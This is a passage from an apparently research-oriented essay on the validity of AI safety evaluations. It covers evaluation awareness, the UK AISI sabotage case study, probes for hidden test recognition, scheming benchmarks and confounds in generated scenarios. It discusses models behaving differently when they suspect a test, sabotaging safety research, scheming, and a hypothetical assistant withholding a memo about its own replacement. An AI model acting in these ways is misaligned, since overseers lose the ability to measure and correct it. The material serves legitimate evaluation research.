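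Existing results don't show which outcome to expect. Lin cites a study in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' moral preferences. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that rewording the user's instructions made practically no difference to unsanctioned behaviour, while changes relevant to the task, such as how theatrical a security alert sounded, had large effects.

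## Realism and test recognition as separate properties of a scenario

A theatrical security alert could change a target's behaviour by making the stakes seem higher or by making the scenario look like a test. Testers usually address the second possibility by making their scenarios more realistic, which often helps. But realism, test recognition and successful manipulation are separate properties, and a rating of one is weak evidence about the others.

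A scenario is realistic to the extent that it resembles situations the target could meet in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is the target's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A manipulation succeeds if it changes the intended construct, here the threat of replacement.

A version A memo could have any one of these properties without the other two. If the tester copies a genuine office memo and changes only the names, the memo is realistic, but the target may take Alder for an employee and so neither suspect a test nor recognise a threat to itself. If the memo comes from "Sample Company Ltd" and breaks off mid-sentence, the target may recognise the test at once and conclude that no replacement is planned. If the memo describes a dental practice with four employees and 900 email servers, people would find it absurd, but the target may believe it and recognise that Friday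 is its last day.

### How awareness can explain a result

Evaluation awareness is a rival explanation for the memo result if the target recognises the test more often in one version than in the other. Suppose that the threat of replacement has no effect in itself, but reads like something from a safety test. The target recognises the test in 40% of the version A runs and 10% of the version B runs. When it does, it acts out the story it thinks the tester wants and withholds the memo 48% of the time. Otherwise it withholds the memo 8% of the time. The overall rates are then:

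Version A: 0.4 × 48% + 0.6 × 8% = 24%

Version B: 0.1 × 48% + 0.9 × 8% = 12%

These are exactly the rates in the experiment, with no contribution from self-preservation.

Awareness can also make an effect look smaller than it is. If the target recognises the test in a third of the version A runs and always forwards the memo when it does, the overall rate of 24% corresponds to 36% in the other runs. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect either kind of error, since a model that recognises a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because its actions seem to have no consequences.

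Equal awareness of the test in both versions makes this rival explanation much less likely, but it can still limit what the tester may conclude. If the target recognises the test in every run, the 12-point gap shows only how the memo's wording affects a target that believes it is being tested. The tester still doesn't know what the target would do with a memo it believed was real. In Kane's chain of inferences, the weakest inference would be the one from the scenarios to real work.

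Researchers cannot solve either problem by discarding the runs in which the target mentions a test. Discarding them carries the same risk as excluding people who fail a manipulation check, and the target may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much test awareness changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. In one, researchers altered the internal activity associated with test awareness, which shifted safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. In another, adding or removing remarks about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often the model acted covertly, but such changes had small effects at most in a similar experiment on open-weight reasoning models. A tester therefore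 can't correct for awareness by assuming that it always makes models look safer.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), which tried to measure several of these properties separately. The study tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research when working as research assistants inside an AI company.

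Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests through Petri. In its standard form, Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake results or unconvincing users. The researchers therefore inspected the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and built a setup that imitated its tools and instructions. This setup presented the target as an internal version of Claude Code working at Anthropic.

Each scenario combined four factors:

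- Research motivation: what the research was supposed to change in a model. Safety-related aims included reducing self-preservation or mistaken whistleblowing, and general aims included improving mathematics or fixing errors in tool use.
- Research activity: the work itself, such as generating training data, summarising experiments or choosing monitors.
- Replacement threat: whether the research concerned the target itself or a different model.
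- Autonomy: whether the target worked alone or with a user.

The control for the replacement threat is imperfect. Souly and colleagues note that a target working on a different model could still see that model as its own replacement.

#### Comparing simulated sessions with real ones

A model can recognise a test from its environment, for example when a tool returns fake-looking output, or from its task, when the task involves a sensitive decision that models rarely face in practice. To separate these two causes, Souly and colleagues collected logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each session, and the test setup then simulated sessions with the same tasks. If a model could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, the environment would be the likely reason.

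The researchers questioned models about the transcripts in two ways. In a pairwise comparison, a model read two transcripts in random order and chose the one more likely to come from an evaluation. In after-the-fact questioning, they loaded a transcript into the model's context as though the model had just taken part in it, and asked whether it came from an evaluation. GPT-5 was not included in either exercise.

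On ordinary tasks, the models could barely distinguish the simulation from real work. Most did worse than chance in the pairwise comparison, and the best model, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. When questioned afterwards, the models described real and simulated sessions as evaluations at similar rates.

The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise as tests. All three models found them more test-like than the real sessions, often citing the sensitive situations and high stakes. The new setup improved on standard Petri, since Sonnet 4.5 judged its sabotage transcripts less test-like than Petri's 74% of the time, but the task itself still looked like a test even in a convincing environment.

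Souly and colleagues argue that some tasks may unavoidably make models suspect a test, but that this need not invalidate the test. Models that met the same tasks in deployment would be just as suspicious there, so the test would still represent deployment. This argument seems right for tasks that are already common, but it is less reassuring for tests of whether models sabotage safety research, because a model might stop suspecting a test once such research became routine. The result on ordinary tasks does not guarantee that the environment was equally convincing in the sabotage scenarios, where the model running the test was also trying to provoke misconduct.

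#### Unprompted suspicion

The researchers also had a language model search the sabotage transcripts for remarks about a possible test, and people reviewed the transcripts it flagged. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. Opus 4.1 generally had a lower rate than either. GPT-5's rate was zero, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Models that mentioned a possible test often went on to do the task and later reasoned as though the situation were real, so a mention does not show a settled belief.

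Petri can roll a conversation back, which complicates the count of the target's remarks about testing. The model running the test may roll back when the target becomes suspicious, so the final branch of a conversation tends to contain fewer such remarks. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the testing model might sometimes stop at a branch where it merely failed to notice the target's awareness. They therefore report separate figures for the final branch, any branch and the average over branches.

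The replacement threat generally made the pre-release Opus 4.5 less certain that it was really working inside Anthropic, which bears directly on the memo experiment. A cue meant to change the threat also changed suspicion, which is how the false effect arose in the example with 40% and 10%. Removing the threat did not change the overall rate at which models refused the work, so the extra suspicion had no visible effect on refusals, though opposing effects could have cancelled out.

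#### Altered controls and false alarms

The general research tasks were meant to be harmless controls. But the model running the tests had instructions to find misalignment, and it sometimes turned a control into a task that a target might object to. For example, it changed a task about improving mathematical performance into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice. Targets sometimes refused to help. A validator who read only the original scenario description would have approved the scenario, because the change happened during the test.

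Souly and colleagues then ran the controls without the instruction to find misalignment. Refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the pre-release Opus 4.5, so pressure from the model running the tests can't fully explain why targets refused the controls.

The grader, a language model, flagged a small share of the transcripts as sabotage. People reviewed a subset of these, and every flag they reviewed was a false positive. In most of them, the target had given a reasonable justification for a suboptimal choice. Without the review, the institute might have reported sabotage that no person could confirm. But reviewing flagged transcripts does not reveal how much sabotage the grader missed. The researchers also found the grader hard to improve because they had no confirmed case to learn from.

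The study found no confirmed sabotage, but the models could recognise the scenarios as tests when asked. The result is some evidence that these models don't sabotage safety research, though it would be the same if they held back whenever they suspected a test. The evidence on refusals generalises somewhat better, because Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice to help with the researchers' own work, once when they asked it to format descriptions of these scenarios.

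### Measuring what the target recognises

Spontaneous remarks set only a lower bound on awareness. Donnelly and colleagues cite a later comparison by the institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 detected evaluations 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards, and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two releases, so anyone who counted only the remarks would have concluded that awareness had declined.

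Asking a model directly whether a transcript is a test gives something closer to an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. Li and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the institute's case study, collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use and asked 12 models to classify them. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

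Li and colleagues also found two biases that could affect earlier studies. The first comes from how the question is worded. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, and using the same set for every model lowered the measured score by up to 0.08. The second comes from which model took part in the real conversations. When six models each produced transcripts and judged the transcripts of all six, the model that produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use.

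This second bias may have affected the institute's comparison. All its real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. For the two Opus models, a difference in style could have made the simulation easier or harder to recognise.

GPT-5.4's answers show that a task can seem practical to a model even when the model recognises it as a test. On two benchmarks, one of software problems and one of professional tasks, GPT-5.4 chose "evaluation" 0 to 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind a transcript, but more than 89% of the time when asked about the origin of the same transcripts.

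Asking a model whether a scenario is a test may make it suspicious. Li and colleagues' scoring method is unaffected if the question raises suspicion equally for evaluations and real use, but they can't rule out that it raises suspicion more for ambiguous transcripts. They also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. In the memo experiment, the tester could ask copies of the target the same questions in both versions. The absolute rates might be wrong, but a clear difference between the versions would be a warning that test awareness could explain the result.

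#### Looking for unstated awareness

Researchers can try examining a model's internal activity instead of asking the model whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six open-weight models studied, with a score above 0.7 on the same kind of scale. But such a probe might detect only the wording typical of exam questions.

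To check a probe properly, a researcher needs to know whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this recognition visible by training Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents. The documents described a family of models that put the symbol § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning while still producing the symbol. The researchers then used ten probes and two other kinds of tool, all built on the original model, to try to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared. None consistently did better than chance.

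How much this counts against the tools depends on how well the symbol tracks awareness. The trained model, when told that it belonged to the invented family, used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On HarmBench's harmful requests, the rate was 5.0%, rising to 94.3% when the instructions also stated that this was an evaluation. But in the Agentic Misalignment agent scenarios, the rate was 0.2%, and the same statement raised it only to 0.4%, although the original model had voiced suspicion of an evaluation in 13.5% of its attempts at them. The symbol therefore seems to work best for exam questions and hardly at all for scenarios like the memo experiment, where testers most need to detect unstated awareness.

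### What three benchmarks asked their raters

Raters can judge both whether a scenario is realistic and whether it tests the intended behaviour, but designers don't always ask for both judgements or report them separately. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested agents with 1,072 scenarios in 16 categories of unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.4 wrote 960 of them by expanding on examples from human experts. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair et al., 2026) used three models to write 400 scenarios about scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covered 37 behaviours with 904 scenarios. People wrote some of these and reviewed the others, which were generated with Bloom or Petri.

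| | Jia and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues | Petrova and Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated the scenarios | Two annotators | Qwen3-32B, and people | Five people per scenario, from a pool of 100 |
| Scenarios rated | 160 | 200 by Qwen, 40 by people | 100 |
| Realism | 4.31 out of 5 | Qwen: 3.21 out of 4; people: 2.70 to 3.88, depending on the question | Plausibility 3.86 and naturalness 3.91 out of 5 |
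| Intended construct | Correct risk label: 4.28 out of 5 | No direct rating | Scenario fit: 4.17 out of 5 |
| Agreement between raters | 91.9% on pass or fail | None given with the ratings | None given with the ratings |

Jia and colleagues separated the two properties most clearly. Their annotators rated realism, then separately rated whether each scenario matched its assigned risk category. A third rating, for tool design, averaged 4.73. It is partly relevant to the construct because it covers whether the target has both a safe and a risky course of action.

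The agreement of 91.9% is much weaker evidence than it looks, because two people rejecting scenarios at random, at the same low rates as the annotators, would have agreed about as often. An annotator's judgment counted as a pass if all three ratings were at least 3, and 307 of the 320 judgments were passes. The annotators disagreed about 13 scenarios, which accounts for all 13 failing judgments, so they never rejected the same scenario. The sample may also make the benchmark look better than it is, because it followed the order in which scenarios came out of the quality filter.

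The ratings in Ruan and colleagues concern realism, such as whether the organisation could exist and whether a real person might have the stated incentive. The solvability rating also bears on whether the tasks measure scheming. The designers wanted every task to be solvable without scheming, so that a target would not appear to scheme because it had no honest way to succeed. Human raters gave solvability 2.70 out of 4, the lowest score on any question and below the 3 that the rubric defines as "realistic". Some of the apparent scheming could therefore be a response to tasks that were hard to complete honestly.

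These ratings also don't establish that the benchmark's manipulations worked. Ruan and colleagues report that giving the target an explicit long-term goal greatly increased scheming, to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which they give the figure. But the office setting could be realistic even if adding the goal also changed something else in the scenario. They saw no evidence of evaluation awareness in the targets' reasoning, but acknowledge that the targets may have been aware without stating it.

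Petrova and Burden asked how well each scenario tested the behaviour it claimed to test (its fit). They averaged this rating with those for plausibility, naturalness, clarity and importance, and called the result "Overall Realism". The overall average was 4.10, but the average for plausibility and naturalness alone was 3.89. The combined score could also hide a serious fault, because a scenario rated 1 on fit and 5 on everything else would still receive 4.2. Fit most needed separate treatment because it varied more than the other ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.57 compared with 0.42 to 0.46.

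The models' general alignment scores correlated at 0.72 with an index of capability, so capability could account for about half the variation in those scores. More capable models may really be better aligned, or the scenarios may partly measure how well a model works out what the tester wants.

#### Agreement with the judges

All three teams also compared their model judges with people, which tests the scoring rather than the scenarios. Jia and colleagues had pairs of annotators label 160 transcripts as safe or unsafe. The pairs agreed on 80% of the transcripts, and the rest were ambiguous enough to divide them. GPT-5.4, the main judge, matched 78.1% of the individual labels and 85.2% of the labels on which a pair agreed. The judge therefore agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other.

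Ruan and colleagues collected human labels for 250 transcripts. Two annotators labeled 50 of these, with an agreement score of 0.78. They report that their monitor, which runs on Qwen3-32B, had 83.03% accuracy, the same precision, and 100% recall. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that people also considered scheming, and recall is the share of scheming transcripts that the monitor flagged. With perfect recall, accuracy can equal precision only if the monitor never correctly cleared a transcript, so it must have flagged every transcript in the comparison, including the roughly 17% that people considered innocent. Labeling every transcript as scheming would therefore produce the same scores, including the headline F1 score of 90.73%, which combines precision and recall.

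Petrova and Burden had five people score each of 50 conversations. The average human score had a correlation of 0.84 with the score from the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, and the two scores were within one point for 84% of the conversations. But when people and the judge selected the specific faults they had seen, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Petrova and Burden suggest that ambiguous criteria or the annotation interface may have caused this. It is also possible that the judge marked conversations down for something other than the behaviour the conversations were meant to test.

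## Confounds and narrow sampling in generated items

Raters who judge scenarios one at a time can't detect a flaw in the comparison between two versions. A memo about the target's replacement and a memo about another program's replacement may both be realistic but differ in ways that raters can't see by reading either one alone. A large set of such pairs may also repeat a few situations so closely that it provides far less evidence than its size suggests.

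### What readers infer from one changed fact

Hidden differences are also a problem in survey experiments, in which political scientists describe an imaginary situation, vary one detail and compare people's reactions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that people who read that a country is a democracy also become more likely to think it is in Europe. If they then oppose attacking it, the reason may be its location rather than its form of government.

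Two versions of a text are information equivalent if each reader would have the same background beliefs after reading either one. Random assignment can't ensure this, because the text itself causes the differences in belief. If the versions lead to different background beliefs that affect the outcome, the measured effect of the text need not bear any relation to the effect of the belief that the experimenter wanted to study. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments and found any sign that researchers were aware of this problem in only 14% of them.

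They also propose a way to predict which beliefs will shift. Readers know roughly which facts go together, and they update their beliefs accordingly. A text should therefore shift their beliefs about the same background facts that would confound a study of real cases. Language models learn such associations from text, so they probably make similar inferences, like the model that took a higher price to mean that competitors' prices had risen too.

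In the memo experiment, the target, Alder, could draw at least three further conclusions from the sentence "We will replace Alder on Friday." It may infer urgency, because the office has only days to prepare for losing its email assistant. It may infer hostility, because people often replace things that have disappointed them. Or it may infer secrecy. Employers seldom ask someone to circulate the announcement of their own dismissal, so the target may suspect that it received the memo by mistake and hold it until somebody confirms. The judge would record a withheld memo whether or not the motive was caution about confidentiality.

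A generator can make the problem worse by writing these associations into the text. If a tester asks for a memo announcing an AI assistant's replacement, the generator may well add "effective immediately" or a request not to discuss the matter with the system, because such details suit the story. A careful reader can find these additions by comparing the two versions. The target's inferences are harder to find because they don't appear in the memo.

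### Minimal edits and placebo tests

To keep the generator from adding other differences, the tester can have it write one memo and then use a script to replace the name Alder with Birch, the name of an unrelated program. The two versions then differ only in the name, but the target can still draw different conclusions from them.

Changing one sentence in a scenario can also change what readers assume about the rest of it. In 2015, Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support using force against a country that was developing nuclear weapons. In the basic design, the two versions differed only in a sentence saying whether or not the country was a democracy and was likely to remain so. The team then asked what respondents thought ten background features, including the country's wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States, had been like ten years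 earlier, so that nobody would take them for consequences of democracy. The groups' answers differed significantly on all ten, in the predicted direction. Telling people that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, did not noticeably reduce these differences.

Dafoe and colleagues call these questions placebo tests because the answers should be the same in both groups. A tester could ask copies of the target similar questions, such as whether the sender meant the target to read the memo, or how satisfied the office was with its software last year. A good placebo question is about something that the changed text might suggest and that could affect the behaviour, but that the stated fact could not have caused. The staff's distress fails the last condition because replacing an assistant may really upset people. It could still explain the withheld memos, so the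 tester would have to deal with it another way, perhaps by making Birch a program that the staff like just as much. Finding no difference on a placebo question is reassuring only if the test was large enough to detect one.

The tester can also write a placebo memo that keeps the suspected side effects of version A but removes the threat to the target. It might announce that the office will dismiss its receptionist on Friday, which is about as awkward to circulate as version A. If the target also withheld this memo in 24% of runs, the threat would seem a poor explanation for the original result. But dismissing a person may upset the staff more than replacing software, so the equal rates could have different causes. A placebo's usefulness depends on how well the tester guesses which side effects matter, and even filler that seems neutral can change what a text means.

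### Fixing the background

If the target might infer something unwanted, the tester can state the facts in both versions. Both memos could say that the office manager wrote them, approved them for all staff, and has been happy with both programs. Dafoe and colleagues tried this by specifying the imaginary country's military strength, trade and alliances. The groups' beliefs about these features and closely related ones moved closer together, though the differences almost never disappeared. The differences stayed large on region, wealth, religion, race and oil, which the text did not specify.

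Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, study why a treatment works by supplying or omitting information about a possible intermediate cause. Suppose the 12-point gap in withholding nearly vanishes when both memos state that the manager has approved them for circulation. Doubts about confidentiality would then probably explain much of the gap. Dafoe and colleagues caution that this inference needs an assumption much like information equivalence, namely that the added sentence changes only the belief the researcher is targeting.

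Adding more facts eventually makes a scenario implausible. No Western European democracy uses Sharia law in criminal trials, and a survey reader who met one that did would find it hard to take the rest seriously. A scenario that describes at length how fond an office is of the assistant it is replacing may make the target suspect a test. Adding a fact can even widen a difference. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of placing the imaginary country in the Middle East, where being a democracy predicts a country's religion better than it does in the world as a whole.

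Dafoe and colleagues had more success with stories in which the crucial fact came about by accident, a design they call an embedded natural experiment. In one story, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president dies and the military takes over in one version, while in the other the president survives and so does the democracy. Readers' background beliefs differed much less on most features than they had with a plain statement of the form of government, but the story changed beliefs about the form of government nearly as much. In the memo experiment, the office could have two equally good programs, Alder and Birch, and toss a coin to decide which to replace. Losing the toss would imply nothing about Alder's performance or the staff's opinion of it. The coin toss would not remove the secrecy confound, though, because the target may still respond to the possibility that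 it was not supposed to read about its own replacement.

The chance event also has to be convincing. In another experiment by Dafoe and colleagues, a firm allocated free childcare places by lottery, but winners and losers still formed somewhat different impressions of the firm. The winners may have inferred that it offered many places and the losers that it offered few, so a tester should state the odds. The chance event can also introduce its own confound, as when readers sympathise with a president who survives a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues checked for this with a reversed story in which the killing of a dictator led to democracy, and obtained a similar estimate. The result still applies mainly to the kind of country in the story.

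In every design of the nuclear weapons experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy. A failure of information equivalence is therefore a reason to doubt a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

### Crossing the threat with other features

Another remedy is to vary the suspected confounds independently of the threat. The tester could generate each memo as urgent or calm, hostile or friendly, and confidential or public, with Alder or Birch as the program to be replaced. That makes 2⁴ = 16 versions of each memo. Urgency then appears equally often with and without the threat, and the tester can see whether the threat increases withholding among the calm, friendly, public memos as well as the others. Järviniemi and colleagues used this kind of design for their 12 factors.

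Crossing works well against differences that a generator would otherwise write into one version more often than another. It works less well against the target's inferences, since the target may still find a friendly memo ominous if the memo dismisses it. Some combinations will be odd, such as a confidential memo that the target has to send to everyone. The number of versions also doubles with each added two-way feature, reaching 1,024 with ten, so researchers usually have a program draw combinations at random. Testers can't count 16 versions of a memo as 16 independent pieces of evidence, because they are all variations of the same item.

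### Why many items can amount to few observations

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described an error he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies his argument to claims about GPT-4, retells a thought experiment Clark took from an earlier author. One researcher tests people on randomly chosen nouns and verbs and finds significantly higher values for the nouns. Another does the same with different words and finds significantly higher values for the verbs. Each result may be correct for the words used. The mistake is to generalise to all nouns and verbs using statistics that allow for chance in the choice of people but not in the choice of words.

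Large numbers of participants don't make up for a narrow sample of items. Mitterer (2022), in *A "names-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in studies of name-based racial discrimination*, criticizes a study on these grounds because it emailed more than 250,000 people but used only ten sender names. According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, if the sample of stimuli stays the same, the chance of detecting a real effect typically doesn't approach certainty even with unlimited participants. Its example is the risky shift, the supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals. Almost all the research on it used one set of items, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

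Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that using too few stimuli also threatens construct validity. Researchers had tested whether jurors believe children less than adults by showing them one child or one adult giving the same scripted testimony, and their results conflicted. Wells and two other colleagues then used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults as witnesses, and had seven mock jurors rate each one. Credibility varied far more within age groups than between them, and a random eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult. The earlier researchers had attributed differences between two individuals to age.

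Using two stimuli per category is only slightly better. If children and adults are equally credible on average, there is a one-in-three chance that both children will outrank both adults or the reverse. With enough jurors, that chance ordering becomes statistically significant. A single unlucky pair can also reverse a real difference. Wells and Windschitl give an example in which adults are more credible and the two groups' scores overlap by half. A researcher who picks one child and one adult at random would get the wrong order 10.7% of the time.

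They exempt stimuli that appear in every condition, such as the same photograph shown with different instructions. In the memo experiment, this exemption covers the offices if each one appears in both versions, but it doesn't cover the sentence that carries the threat. If a tester put "We will replace Alder on Friday" into all 200 version A memos, the sample would contain only one threat, and some peculiarity of that sentence could explain the whole result.

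Running each memo many times shows how the target responds to that memo, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of memos. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a model's output varies from run to run, so a researcher who takes one response per prompt may mistake random variation for an effect of wording. To learn whether the target responds the same way to other memos, a tester also needs memos that were written independently.

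### The design effect

When items come in groups of similar variants, statisticians calculate the loss of information with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of variants per base scenario and *r* is the correlation between results for variants of the same scenario. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would estimate an average equally well.

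Suppose a generator writes 10 scenarios and makes 5 variants of each, for 50 items, and *r* is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the set provides as much information as 50/3, or about 17, independent items. That number would be 50 if variants of the same scenario were no more alike than other items (*r* = 0), and 10 if they always produced identical results (*r* = 1).

Adding more variants per scenario soon helps very little. With 100 variants of each scenario, the 1,000 items would be equivalent to about 19.8 independent ones, and the total could never exceed 10/0.5 = 20, however many variants were added. Doubling the number of scenarios to 20, with 5 variants each, would give the equivalent of about 33 independent items.

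This can change the conclusion of the memo experiment. If the 200 pairs were independent, chance would produce the 12-point gap in fewer than one experiment in 500. But if the generator made them from 40 base memos with 5 variants each, and the gap between versions A and B correlates at 0.5 among variants of the same memo, the design effect is again 3. The standard error then grows by a factor of √3, and a gap this large would arise by chance in about one experiment in 14. The correlation that matters here is between the gaps. Comparing within pairs cancels out the target's tendency to withhold some offices' memos more often in both versions, but it doesn't cancel out the variation that arises if the threat works in some offices and not in others.

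A tester can estimate *r* from the results. Lin recommends reporting it along with the number of groups, and using special corrections when there are few groups. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), which re-examines the mathematics benchmark GSM-Symbolic, describes the remedy that psychologists and linguists adopted after Clark, which was to fit mixed-effects models. These models treat items as a sample and estimate how much results vary between them. But these methods can account only for variation in the data. If one generator wrote all 40 base memos about the same kind of office, the results can't show how the target would behave in kinds of offices that the generator never writes about.

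### What Bloom's choice of models changed

Bloom's diversity setting determines how many of its scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, 50 items consist of ten scenarios in five versions each, as in the calculation above. Gupta and colleagues built six sets at different settings, and a model that read each set rated those with higher settings as more diverse. This confirms that the setting changes the text, but it doesn't show how much independent information the target's responses provide.

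They did not publish a value of *r*, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Their results suggest that *r* could be high for some behaviours. Variants of the same base scenario scored much alike when their average score was very high or very low, but varied a lot when it was middling. Some of that pattern is unavoidable on a scale from 1 to 10, since an average near either end leaves little room for variation.

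Gupta and colleagues also tested how much the questions depend on the model that generates them, by asking four models for 100 political questions suitable for testing bias. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a strong Democratic slant than the others did, Kimi K2 wrote more with a strong conservative slant, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok mostly wrote questions asking for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi leaned towards questions about policy. Adding two example questions, one from each side, made Opus's questions more charged in both directions. Letting it search the web and pointing it to the two parties' platforms made them largely neutral and overwhelmingly about policy. A model classified all the questions, so any bias in how it judges neutrality may have affected these results. The findings on reasoning effort are inconsistent. According to the main text,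 it had no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but according to the appendix, turning extended reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.

The model that simulates the user can matter as much as the one that writes the scenario. Gupta and colleagues tested Claude models instructed to behave oddly, for example by becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation. Four models simulated the user in the same 50 scenarios for each of three such behaviours, and Opus 4.1 judged all the results. When GPT-5 simulated the user, the artificially cheerful model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one. With the other simulators, the difference was about 6 points. A tester who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the two models were nearly the same.

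Comparisons between target models were sometimes more stable than their scores. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves when judging options, and measured the agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts and 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the testing model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every setup, but the order of the other three varied considerably.

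### Using several generators

If the choice of generator changes the questions this much, one response is to use several. This prevents one model's habits, and any advantage it might have on items it wrote itself, from determining the whole test. It does not remove confounds that the generators share.

Suppose four generators write memo pairs, and each makes the threat version sound somewhat more hostile. The pairs show gaps in withholding of 4, 6, 10 and 12 points, all caused by the tone. The average is 8 points, and adding more generators with the same habit would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error. Language models are trained on many of the same stories about machines that resist being switched off, so a shared habit like this is quite likely. Gupta and colleagues found a shared habit in their political questions. No configuration they tried, with any of their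 four generators, produced many questions about culture.

When generators have opposite faults, pooling their items can make the set look better on average than the individual items are. A set that combines Democratic-slanted items from Grok with conservative-slanted items from Kimi may be balanced overall, but neither half is a good test of how a target handles neutral questions.

Using several generators is more useful if the tester compares their results before averaging them. If the threat increases withholding by 12 points in one model's memos and by 1 point in another's, something in the writing probably affects the result, and the tester can look for it. Simonsohn (2025) makes a similar case for individual items in *Stimulus Plots*. He thinks the tradition following Clark focuses too much on large samples and sophisticated averages, and that researchers should instead choose stimuli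 that help rule out confounds and then examine the effect of each one. In his view, five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often enough.

Simonsohn and two colleagues reanalysed a study that used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed when it was intentional. The average supported the hypothesis, but nearly half of the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the secret to get him help rather than to punish him. The average alone would have hidden this problem, even with 2,000 stories.

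Five to ten memos might be enough to investigate why a target withholds a memo, but not to estimate how often it would do so across office work. For that estimate, Clark's advice to sample widely still seems right. Testers of language models can do both more easily than psychologists, because they can run the target 100 times on a single memo and measure that memo's effect quite precisely. Among 200 pairs, some will show large effects by chance, so Simonsohn's plots include the spread that chance alone would produce if every item had the same true effect.

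Items that a model acts out are harder to inspect in this way. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, note that language models let researchers create personalised and interactive stimuli, and ask how much control the researchers keep. In a Bloom conversation, the simulated user reacts to the target, so the target can face different events in two runs of the same item. If the simulated user pushes harder whenever the scenario mentions a replacement, the versions with and without that mention will diverge during the test, even if they began as a minimal pair. The tester can prevent this by fixing every message in advance, which Bloom allows for single-turn tests. For longer conversations, someone has to compare the transcripts as well as the items.

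## When checks by models are circular

People are slow at comparing hundreds of memos and transcripts, so a tester will probably give most of that work to another model. This helps only if the second model detects faults that the generator didn't. Validation is circular when its verdict depends on the same source of error it should detect.

A check is circular when the error it is meant to catch also distorts the check itself. A ruler that is a centimetre too short gives the same wrong length for a table every time, but it can still show whether the table's legs are equally long. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) uses a broader test. It treats a pipeline as circular if the same model writes and rates an answer to a survey question, and compares this to a student grading their own exam. The warning is sound for that case, because such ratings can look reliable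 merely by being consistent with the model's own biases. But the same rule would exclude harmless checks. If a model writes a memo and a tester asks it whether the sentence "We will replace Alder on Friday" appears there, the model's assumptions about office life will hardly affect the answer. A check can also be circular when it uses two models from different companies, if both have learned that an announcement about replacing an AI naturally sounds hostile.

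Circularity can enter a machine-made test through:

- Shared errors. The generator makes a mistake, and the validator makes it too or sees nothing wrong with it.
- Selection on the outcome. The tester keeps the items that produced the expected behaviour, then treats the behaviour as evidence that the items work.
- Resemblance to the target. The validator has the same blind spots as the model under test, so it accepts whatever the target gets wrong.

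### What an approval is worth

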